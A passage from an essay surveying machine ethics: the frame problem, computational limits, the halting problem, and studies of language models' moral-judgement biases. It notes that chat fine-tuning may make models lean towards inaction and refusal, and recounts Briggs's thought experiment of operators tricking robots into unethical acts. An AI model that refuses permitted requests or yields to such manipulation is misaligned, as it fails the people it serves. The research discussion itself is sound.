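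Baum and colleagues write θ for what the robot knows and Ω<sub>θ</sub> for the set of all states of the world consistent with θ. The robot could choose the act with the greatest expected utility across these states. Suppose a patient needs resuscitation now, and the robot has enough power to do it but not to get back to its charger afterwards. If further emergencies are likely, leaving to recharge may have the greatest expected utility. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay and resuscitate the patient, partly because nobody who saw it leave would trust it again.

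They therefore add ranked moral principles that apply to the actual state of the world, whatever the robot knows. They hope to give the public "hard guarantees" about its behaviour. But the proof implies that if Ω<sub>θ</sub> contains two states with no permitted act in common, no program that works from θ alone can guarantee that the robot obeys the principles.

### What a missing distinction costs

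The assumption that no act is permissible in both situations is too strong for the nursing home, since waking a sleeping resident is usually only a nuisance. We can drop it and compare harms instead. Suppose 2% of the people the robot classifies as asleep are unconscious. Let the harm be 100 for ignoring an unconscious person, 1 for waking a sleeper, and 0 for the right response to either.

| What the robot does | Average cost per person |
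|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 |
| Wakes everyone | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Uses a free test that always tells fainting from sleep | 0 |
| Uses a free test that is wrong about 5% of each group | 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.15 |

With only the old label, the robot should wake everyone, although 98 of every 100 people it disturbs will have been asleep. This recommendation reverses if the loss from waking a sleeper is more than about 2.04. The robot should then leave everyone alone, including the people who had fainted. A reliable test would let the robot wake only those who had fainted, and would be worth up to 0.98 per person. Even the imperfect test removes about 85% of the expected loss.

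More data in the old categories would not help. After another 10,000 nights, the robot might have a very precise estimate of how often it labels residents "asleep", but that label would still cover both residents who are sleeping and residents who have fainted. Records of which residents the nurses later found unconscious would help, because they separate the two groups. The 2% figure also has to come from outside the robot, since the robot has no label for fainting.

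The result limits only policies that rely solely on the current representation, so memory is one way around it. A robot that also remembers its earlier labels can distinguish a resident who went from "awake" to "asleep" in two seconds from one who took twenty minutes. It still has three labels, but it can also use their order and timing. The bound then applies only to situations that share the whole remembered history.

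The robot could also avoid the problem by choosing a cautious act that is permissible whether a person is asleep or has fainted. For example, it could ask a nurse to check everyone it classifies as "asleep". If the nurse's time counted as a loss of 0.2 per request, the average loss would be 0.2, much less than the loss from waking everyone. The nurse would also give the robot information that its sensors could not. A designer can make this request a fixed rule, so the robot doesn't need to suspect that anyone has fainted.

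Asking works less well when the nurse is busy or a wrong answer is likely, and some situations leave no time to ask. Crash investigators have found real vehicles whose categories poorly matched what was on the road. A car at speed may also have no harmless option.

### The frame problem

The proof assumes that somebody has noticed the missing distinction. To prevent such gaps, a designer has to work out in advance which facts could matter, and this leads to the frame problem.

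*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces the problem to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of logic-based AI. They asked how a program could deal efficiently with the facts that an action leaves unchanged. When the care robot dims a lamp, it should conclude that the room is darker, but also that the woman is still in her armchair, the window is still shut and her medicine is still in the cupboard. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer who listed separately every fact that each action leaves unchanged might have to write almost 50,000 statements. Logicians, including Murray Shanahan, have since developed compact ways to express that most things stay as they are.

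The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a deeper problem about knowledge with a story about three robots. R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb. Its designers build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started another irrelevant proof, when the bomb explodes. Its successor, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

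The story presents the frame problem as a problem of relevance. An agent has to find the few facts that matter without first examining all the others. Compact logic does not solve this, because the agent still has to choose which of many valid conclusions to draw.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs applies the frame problem to ethics. He imagines a robot whose one moral rule forbids knocking down a tower of drinks cans that does not belong to its operator. Applying this rule is trivial once the robot knows what an act will do and who owns the tower, so any wrong act must come from faulty perception, belief or inference.

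In his story, a red tower of cans belongs to somebody who is absent. The first robot, M1, refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then steers M1 in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and M1 drives into the cans. Nobody had told M1 that driving forward could destroy a tower.

A programmer could easily add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw and repaint things, the operator can try many more tricks. Even with a rule for each trick, the robot might spend all its time checking for them. Briggs notes that nobody would want a military robot to calculate millions of possible misuses while an enemy attacked.

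His next robots can talk. GI-1 believes everything the operator says, so the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. GI-2 trusts its working sensors over the operator's word, so the operator tells it that the tower's owner has just given him the tower, a claim no camera can check. GI/PS-1 stops believing the operator once he orders something unethical. This defeats the trickster, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which and cannot get the robot to accept the explanation.

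The trickster and the forgetful user both order the robot to knock down the red tower, so a robot that considers only the order must treat them alike. Briggs suggests that the robot should ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will destroy the tower and still wants to go ahead. A forgetful user will apologise and withdraw the order. However, a good liar might give the same answers as an honest user, and Briggs does not claim to have solved that problem.

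He also discusses a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for a robot with a counter of simulated guilt. The counter goes up whenever the robot learns that it has acted unethically, and the robot then becomes more cautious. The robot doesn't need a correct explanation of its mistake, which is useful if its categories are at fault, but it still has to find out that it made a mistake.

Briggs's robots are imaginary, so his paper gives no evidence of how often such tricks would succeed. But it shows convincingly that a robot with a correct moral rule can still act wrongly. He thinks nothing in principle prevents engineers from solving these problems.

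Cognitive scientists often describe thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that a programmer could write down. This approach has long failed to solve the frame problem, yet people manage to judge what matters. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons take this as evidence that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures morality, and that people can master morality without such a set.

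Such principles are hard to write because each exception seems to have exceptions of its own. For example, you should keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, unless you come across a road accident on the way. But if an ambulance has already arrived, you should probably still go to lunch, unless the crew needs a witness. We recognise these exceptions without having memorised a list.

This makes their second claim plausible, but their first is harder to support in this way. "Do whatever produces the most well-being" has no exceptions, and a utilitarian will say that it captures all of morality. The principle is hard to apply because the agent has to work out which facts affect well-being. The frame problem may therefore show only that a complete principle would be a poor guide to action, which many utilitarians already accept.

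### How far learning helps

Briggs and Dennett had in mind robots whose programmers write the inference rules by hand. A language model instead learns from text which facts tend to be relevant to each other, so programmers don't have to write a rule that a moving wagon carries its load.

Such a model avoids the paralysis of R1D1 and R2D1 because it does not go through its knowledge item by item. It produces each word with a limited amount of arithmetic, and everything it has learned can influence the result. Even if Horgan and Timmons are right that no list of exceptionless moral principles captures morality, a computer might still learn to judge moral relevance, because a trained network follows exact rules of arithmetic but need not contain such a list. This weakens one possible reading of their argument, that computers cannot make such judgments.

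Learned representations can also contain distinctions that no programmer listed. A network trained on many videos of people might separate fainting from sleep because the two look slightly different. It may lose this distinction if engineers label fainting as "asleep" in its training examples and reward it only for choosing correctly among "awake", "asleep" and "absent", because separating the two then earns no reward.

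Language models still make errors like R1's. *ProRAC* (2025), which examines how well they reason about the effects of actions, links their mistakes to three classic problems. Models sometimes lose track of what an action has changed and what it has left alone (the original frame problem). They sometimes miss indirect effects (the ramification problem). In the nursing home, for example, dimming the lamp also makes it harder for a nurse to see that a resident is pale. Models also overlook conditions that an action requires (the qualification problem). A call to the nurse works only if she is on duty, her phone is charged, and other conditions hold that nobody can list in full.

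Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, measured a failure of this last kind. The title refers to a question about whether a user should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. Models from the Gemini and DeepSeek families recommended walking because the distance was short, although the car has to be there to get washed.

Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible for an unstated but obvious reason, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognising the problem and declining to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases. Eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Models did worse when the requests contained more irrelevant numbers. Kilov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they placed the relevant facts of moral cases among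 irrelevant ones.

These figures exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already fooled a strong model. The 12 models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The pattern of errors is more informative than the rates. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem but complied anyway in 44% of cases, and noticed and declined in only 27%. Wu and colleagues say that it complied 86% of the time after noticing, but they left out the cases in which it declined. Including those lowers the figure to about 56%.

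Wu and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked again in different ways. When the researchers pointed out the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models had already shown in these cases that they knew something was wrong. We can infer little from it about cases in which they noticed nothing.

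A further experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better support. They added a general instruction to check whether the task was feasible, and two models then did substantially better on the whole set. The instruction did not identify what was wrong with any request, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they had seemed to lack. A care robot running on such a model might have the information that a person who has fainted can look asleep, and still dim the lamp. An instruction to consider other explanations first could help, but the robot's designers would have to think of adding it.

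### Computing time

Even an agent with suitable categories and accurate facts needs time to work out what to do. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) surveys how much computing various moral theories require. He uses complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If it grows like 2ⁿ, a computer twice as fast can only increase n by one in the same time.

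Stenseke begins with the generous assumption that a consequentialist agent can consult an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any act or plan. To find the best of n single acts, the agent consults it n times, which is easy. But acts can interact, so the best plan may not consist of the acts that are best individually. If the agent can perform any combination of the n acts, it has 2ⁿ − 1 plans to compare. If their order matters too, the number grows roughly like n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

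Four possible acts give 15 combinations if order is ignored, or 64 plans if order matters. Suppose a care robot has 20 possible jobs for the night and can evaluate a billion plans a second. It could compare all 1,048,575 combinations in about a millisecond, but comparing every ordered plan would take about 210 years.

Real agents have no oracle, and Stenseke collects results on the further problems they face. Several of these results classify problems by how hard they are to compute. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists believe that solving them can take an unreasonable amount of time. No algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem.

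| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes | NP-hard |
| Approximating those probabilities | also NP-hard |
| Finding the best plan when the agent sees only part of the situation, over a limited time | PSPACE-complete |
| The same task over unlimited time | undecidable |
| Checking whether a plan is permissible under a duty-based theory | steps grow in proportion to the size of the problem |
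| Checking whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |

The last two results, from work by Felix Lindner and colleagues, seem to favour machines that follow rules. A rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply. But Stenseke points out that it works only if whatever the machine classes as X really is X, and Y is the right response to every instance of X. If "asleep" includes people who have fainted, the care robot can apply "do not disturb people who are asleep" instantly and still do harm. The designers of a rule-following machine therefore have to do much of the difficult work before the machine starts running.

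Learning could take over some of that work, but it has limits too. Suppose a learner is looking for the correct rule among a finite number of candidates. Stenseke gives a standard formula for how many random examples it needs:

n = (1/ε) ln(number of candidate rules / δ)

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, about 230 examples are enough. This guarantee requires that a perfectly accurate rule is among the candidates and that the examples come from the same source as later cases. If every candidate treats fainting as sleep, no number of examples would secure the guarantee. Stenseke quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that the builders of a learning machine must decide beforehand "what things are to be taken as similar or equal".

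Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The conclusion depends on his choice to look mainly at exact solutions in the worst case, for problems with clearly defined inputs and goals. Many of the results also rely on the widely held conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly (P ≠ NP). He acknowledges that small problems remain manageable and that special structure can make large ones easy. For example, an agent can calculate probabilities quickly if the causes form a simple chain.

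The most important qualification is that ethics rarely requires the best possible plan. A night nurse who visits her patients in a sensible order has done nothing wrong, even if a slightly better order existed. Stenseke replies that anyone who accepts approximate solutions has to say how close to the best is close enough. That is a fair demand, but we already judge whether a nurse's order is good enough without first finding the best one. His results count against machines that are supposed to maximise value exactly, but they provide little evidence about whether a machine can reliably do something acceptable.

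They also do not refute consequentialism. As Stenseke notes, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts and did not ask people to calculate before each one. He proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", under which a theory that aims to guide an agent should require only computations the agent can carry out. This resembles Smith's requirement that agents be able to use a principle, but adds a limit on time and memory. Stenseke also applies the thesis to people, but warns that this rests on speculative assumptions about how human minds work. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) likewise proposes a formal framework for analysing what moral problems demand of finite agents.

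### The halting problem

Passamonti's more ambitious argument in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) summarises the proof. Suppose somebody claims to have such a program, called the decider. We can then write another program that uses the decider to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the decider predicts that it will stop, and stops if the decider predicts that it will run for ever, so the decider is wrong either way.

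Passamonti infers that an artificial agent cannot know in advance whether its moral reasoning will reach an answer. He imagines a military drone that has to decide whether to attack a target protected by human shields. The drone might compute forever without deciding, whereas he thinks a human operator would always reach a decision. He concludes that such machines cannot be moral agents.

Turing's theorem proves less than the argument requires. It shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but we can often prove that a particular program will. For example, a drone program that scores ten options and picks the highest will finish. Passamonti writes that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", which is false of many simple programs.

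Designers can also make sure that a machine stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and therefore always finishes. A language model could in principle produce words forever, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that calls the model repeatedly could still run without end, but a counter can stop that loop too. Designers can specify a default action for when time runs out.

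A time limit ensures a decision, but not necessarily a good one. The default action has to be acceptable whenever time might run out, so it must be a cautious act of the kind that helped the care robot. Holding fire may be such an act for Passamonti's drone. If the target is about to kill many people, however, even holding fire could be a serious mistake, and Turing's theorem does not help to settle whether it is.

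The theorem does limit the inspection of machines. Melo and colleagues use a related result, Rice's theorem, to show that no program can determine for every possible AI model whether its outputs always meet a given standard. Engineers can still build particular models from parts proved to meet it. If a model always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, an inspector could in theory test every input, but an input of just 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, too many to test. An inspector would also need a correct definition of acceptable output, which Melo and colleagues leave to others.

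If Passamonti's argument worked, it would probably apply to people as well. Many cognitive scientists think that the human mind is a kind of computer. If they are right, people also have no general method for determining in advance whether each of their deliberations will end. If they are wrong, Passamonti still needs separate evidence that human thought does not have this limit, because Turing's theorem applies only to computations.

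It is also not clear that human operators always decide. People sometimes agonise over a choice until it is too late, and we usually still consider them moral agents. When operators do decide in time, a deadline or an order has often cut their thinking short, much as a time limit would for the drone. An operator could also reach a decision every time by tossing a coin, and a drone could be programmed to do the same.

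## Experiments comparing the moral judgements of language models and people

If limits on computation affect people as well as machines, neither has an obvious advantage in moral judgement. Researchers compare the two by giving them the same written cases. Most are dilemmas with no agreed answer, so researchers mainly check whether each respondent is consistent and whether models and people tend to favour the same answers.

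The experiments by Kilov and colleagues showed that a written case helps the respondent by selecting the relevant facts in advance. Good results on such cases are therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice those facts on its own. Poor results are more informative, because an agent that is inconsistent even when given the relevant facts will probably not do better when it has to find them itself.

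### A preference for inaction and for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The results describe an earlier generation of models.

Study 1 used 22 cases and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States. The researchers asked the models either to answer as a person would or to give advice. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that nine of the cases were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these cases. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, on topics such as medically assisted suicide, in which breaking a rule might do more good than harm. In these, the models showed a stronger omission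 bias than people, which is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting.

In many familiar dilemmas, the moral rule requires doing nothing, so a preference for inaction looks the same as respect for the rule. Cheung and colleagues therefore used two versions of several stories. In one, the agent has to act to bring about the greater good, and in the other it has to refrain from acting. Someone who cares only about consequences should act only in the first version, and someone who always follows the rule should act only in the second. The models leaned towards inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule.

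It is debatable whether this preference for inaction is a mistake. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they would not call every such preference a bias. That defence is stronger when acting would harm someone or break a rule than when it would do neither, but the models favoured inaction in both kinds of case.

Study 2, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whichever choice "no" stood for. This second tendency is harder to defend than the first. GPT-4o was the exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates both tendencies with a person who has an important call while a roommate needs help. The table adds a fourth question to complete the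 set.

| Starting point | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Stay on the call (inaction) |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Leave and help (action) |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you go to the call? | Stay and help (inaction) |
| You are with your roommate and the call is about to start | Do you stay and help rather than go to the call? | Go to the call (action) |

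The first two questions offer the same choice in different words. A model that answers "no" to both advises you first to stay on the call and then to leave it. A model with only an omission bias would answer "no", "yes", "no" and "yes" to the four questions in the table, because it would always favour carrying on as before. A model with only a bias towards "no" would answer "no" to all four. An experimenter has to change both the wording and the starting point to distinguish the two biases.

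Such a model might answer "no" both to a nurse who asks "Should I wake her?" and to a colleague who asks "Should I let her sleep?" about the same patient. At least one of them would get bad advice, and neither could tell from a single answer whether it was bad.

Study 3 repeated the tests with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

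According to 404 Media, people answering questions about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none. Concern for other people cannot explain this pull towards inaction, a difference of almost 50 percentage points, since the same good is at stake either way. Some of the models' apparent altruism may have been a preference for leaving things as they were.

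Cheung and colleagues warn that people who rely on such advice could pick up these biases. But they measured only the advice, and one of them, Maximilian Maier, told Dolan that how much it influences people is still an open question.

### Whether the models' bias has the same cause as people's

Study 4 tested whether language models pick up omission bias from the human-written text they learn from, by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The base version had only learned to predict text. Its developer had fine-tuned the chat version, meaning trained it further, to make it a good assistant. The third version, Centaur, was fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and the other two did not.

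If the bias had come from the training text, the base version should have had it too. Cheung and colleagues therefore think both biases probably come from fine-tuning models for chat. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give answers like those rated highly. Cheung and colleagues warn that the intuitions of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

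On this account, a model and a person can both recommend doing nothing, but for different reasons. Human omission bias would then be a poor guide to when a model will recommend inaction, and models would be poor substitutes for people in psychology experiments, a use some researchers have proposed.

The causes may still be connected. If raters have an omission bias, they may prefer cautious answers, and fine-tuning would pass this bias on to the models in another way. Raters' bias would not explain the models' tendency to answer "no" as easily, because people hardly show that tendency. One possible explanation, which Study 4 did not test, is that training chat models to turn down many requests also makes them more likely to answer "no" to questions where "no" is not a refusal.

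The base model's lack of either bias is informative only if its answers otherwise made sense, because a model that did not follow the dilemmas and answered more or less at random would also show neither. Centaur learned from people, who show some omission bias in dilemmas like these, so a faithful imitation should have shown a little of it. The comparison is decent evidence that fine-tuning can create these biases, but weaker evidence that it does so in general, because it covers a single family of models.

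### Whether the answers express moral preferences at all

A deeper criticism of this research is that some experiments may have measured the models' reactions to the format of the question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) made this criticism of a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which put questions from the Moral Machine to several models. Each question described two outcomes of a brake failure, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. Takemoto used the answers to calculate how strongly each model preferred to spare, for example, the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers.

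Oh and Demberg first repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 50,000 scenarios, and got almost exactly the same results. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and nearly all of the model's nine apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or failed to choose. When they instead swapped "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model strongly favoured "Case 1", whatever that case described.

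They also found that the scenarios did not distribute the characters evenly between the labels. If "(B)" spares the older person in 60% of the scenarios that compare ages, a model that always answers "(B)" will seem to favour the old, even though age has no effect on its answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several of the nine points. They conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

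This is convincing as a criticism of method, and it applies to any study that asks each question in only one form. It applies less to Cheung and colleagues, because their second bias is an effect of wording, which they found by varying the wording. But they did not vary the labels and order of the answers as thoroughly as later work has, so their results do not show exactly what made the models more likely to answer "no".

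Answers that don't fit the format are also a problem. Llama 2 sometimes replied that it could not choose because people would die in both cases. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they had to leave it out of the calculation. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to answer, the researchers sent a standard message asking it to pick one of the options. This makes the results easier to compare with people's, but it means that some of the recorded verdicts are ones the model at first declined to give. The paper reports that the two models and people gave similar, rule-based answers in everyday dilemmas.

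*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) extended the driving questions to 52 models. Larger models came closer to human preferences, but newer versions of a model did not consistently do so. Being closer to human preferences is not always better. For example, people in the original survey preferred to spare the physically fit over the less fit, while most of the models in Takemoto's study had the opposite preference, and there is no obvious reason why a car should share the human one.

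The bias towards "no" may extend well beyond ethics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, using questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. Braun concludes that in English, five models instead leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

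The counts in the paper do not support this conclusion. Braun asked about each of 3,394 English items in several ways, including "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". A consistent model would answer "no" to one of these two questions for each item, or 3,394 times in total. Four of the models answered "no" only 2,374 to 2,712 times, so they leaned towards "yes". GPT-4o answered "no" 3,453 times, very close to balance. The conclusion seems to come from a mistaken baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the claim, but Braun compared the number of such answers with the number of times the model had rejected the claim when given two neutral options.

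In these counts, all five models accepted a claim less often when the question stated it as a claim than when the question offered two neutral options. This is roughly the opposite of the human tendency to agree. The result gives no reason to think that a bias towards the word "no" is a general trait of language models.

### Newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examines why models tend to answer "no". The experiment used 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several settings for how much they reason before answering, and collected 1.35 million answers.

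In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "no" usually comes after "yes" and rejects what the question proposes. Huang separated the word, its position and its role as a rejection by asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", printing the options in both orders, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

The largest effects came from the answer words and their order. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" to both questions when the options appeared as "yes or no", so its rate of endorsing the option with the better balance of costs and benefits differed by 91 percentage points between the two wordings. Huang attributes 70 of these points to the word "no" and 21 to its coming last. If the options appeared as "no or yes", the position effect would reverse, and the gap would be 70 − 21 = 49 points.

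GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had a gap of only 8 points, which could be chance. With neutral labels, it strongly favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Huang treats this as a hidden bias that ordinary tests would miss. But when Huang reworded the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had, instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose", the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. It may therefore have more to do with how the model handles those two verbs than with a general tendency to affirm.

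Every model and setting showed at least one such effect, and newer models were not consistently better. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points, and all the effects in Claude Opus 5 were small with maximum reasoning. In other models, reasoning removed one effect but left another. Models did not always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no recorded reasoning on 99% of the questions.

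The effects were also much larger on some dilemmas than on others. Huang estimated each model's view separately by asking it to rate how acceptable each option was, in 24 different forms. Rewording the question could change a model's verdict when these ratings showed it was nearly undecided, but not when they showed a firm view. The consistency in clear cases is fairly reassuring, although people mostly ask for advice about hard ones.

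The ratings themselves were fairly stable from one form to another. Huang also had the models answer in their own words, and two other models recorded which option each answer chose. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers, and they never recorded opposite choices. These choices agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). So the 2026 models Huang tested seem to have reasonably stable, though not necessarily correct, views on these dilemmas, which a badly designed question can hide. Oh and Demberg's advice on method still holds, but their doubt that there is any consistent preference to measure applies much better to Llama 2 than to these models.

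In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used 218 pairs of scenarios to measure omission bias, which Huang did not measure. In one pair, your car has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend can kill it painlessly if you tell him to, and you are asked whether you will. In the second, he is about to kill it unless you stop him, and you are asked whether you will stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. They count one "yes" and one "no" as consistent, because those answers favour the same outcome in both versions.

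| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The number after each of the first six names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. In all three families, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models because it so often chose to intervene in both versions. Most of these models are old or small. Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios, so the table cannot show whether the models were more biased than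 people.

The rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 pairs in the role of five philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the pairs on which at least two of the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30% omission bias on the selected pairs and about 17% on random samples from all 657.

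A more serious problem is that inaction always goes with the answer "no" in these pairs, which correspond to the first and third questions about the roommate. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues find that the bias grows with the disagreement among the five philosophers, and they take this as support for their measure. But a bias towards answering "no" would probably grow in the same way, since Huang found that wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided. The table therefore probably mixes the two biases that Cheung and colleagues tried to separate. There can also be a good reason to answer "no" to both versions, since someone who thinks the decision belongs to the friend, who knows how to do it humanely, might neither give the order nor stop him.

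Lee and colleagues also tried four instructions that might reduce the bias. Asking the model to reason before answering reduced the bias on average, as did asking it to state the relevant moral principle and then apply it. Both instructions made the models more consistent, but they also increased the share of cases in which a model intervened in both versions. Asking the model to argue against its own tentative answer, or to imagine the situation with the default reversed, made the bias worse.

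Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers too early then looks for reasons to defend its answer, much as people do in motivated reasoning. This explanation fits the instruction to argue against a tentative answer better than the instruction to imagine a reversed default, which does not obviously commit the model to anything. Whatever the explanation, asking a model to consider the opposite can make it more biased.

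### Protected attributes

A model can be consistent and still base its choices on facts that should not affect them. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) tested whether personal characteristics, several of which anti-discrimination laws protect, affect the choices of nine models from 2024 and early 2025. In two of the four dilemmas, the model has to choose which of three people to help, either by giving one a lift on a snowy night or by rescuing one from the sea. In the other two, it has to choose a victim from three people, either by throwing one out of a falling balloon or by steering a car without brakes into one.

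The three people differ only in the characteristics being tested. When age is tested, they are 8, 35 and 70 years old. The other characteristics are gender, clothing, colour, race, looks and disability. Xu and colleagues tested the seven characteristics alone and in all 21 possible pairs, making 28 sets. They repeated each set 50 times in each of the four dilemmas, so each of the nine models gave 5,600 answers, for a total of 50,400.

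All nine models had preferences. The open-weight models favoured marginalised groups more strongly and reacted more to the characteristics when choosing a victim. The closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to favour mainstream groups and were more selective when choosing whom to help. Preferences were stronger when the descriptions combined two characteristics.

Some of these preferences may be defensible. A child of 8 in the sea is probably in more danger than an adult of 35, and a disabled person may also be in more danger, so a rescuer could reasonably consider age or disability. It is much harder to find a good reason to prefer somebody for their race or looks.

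The design also gives the models little basis for choosing, because most of the facts it supplies are irrelevant. A fair-minded person might draw lots, but the question requires a name. A model that is indifferent between the three people must therefore pick one, and if it always breaks ties in the same way, it will look strongly prejudiced. The criticism by Oh and Demberg also applies, because a habit of choosing the first person on the list can look like a preference for that person's race unless the order changes.

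In a system that makes real decisions, an arbitrary habit could do as much harm as a prejudice. If thousands of cars ran the same model and it always broke ties against the same group, members of that group would bear all the risk in a tie. A developer could prevent this by having the system choose at random when there is no relevant difference between the people, but the system would first have to recognise those cases.

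### Similar verdicts and similar concepts

Models and people can reach the same verdicts even if they classify moral situations differently. For example, two people may both oppose a case of assisted suicide, one because she classes it as killing and the other because he doubts that the patient consented. They will disagree about a case in which the patient clearly consented. To compare interpretive frameworks, researchers have to look at patterns of judgement across many cases or at the model's internal workings.

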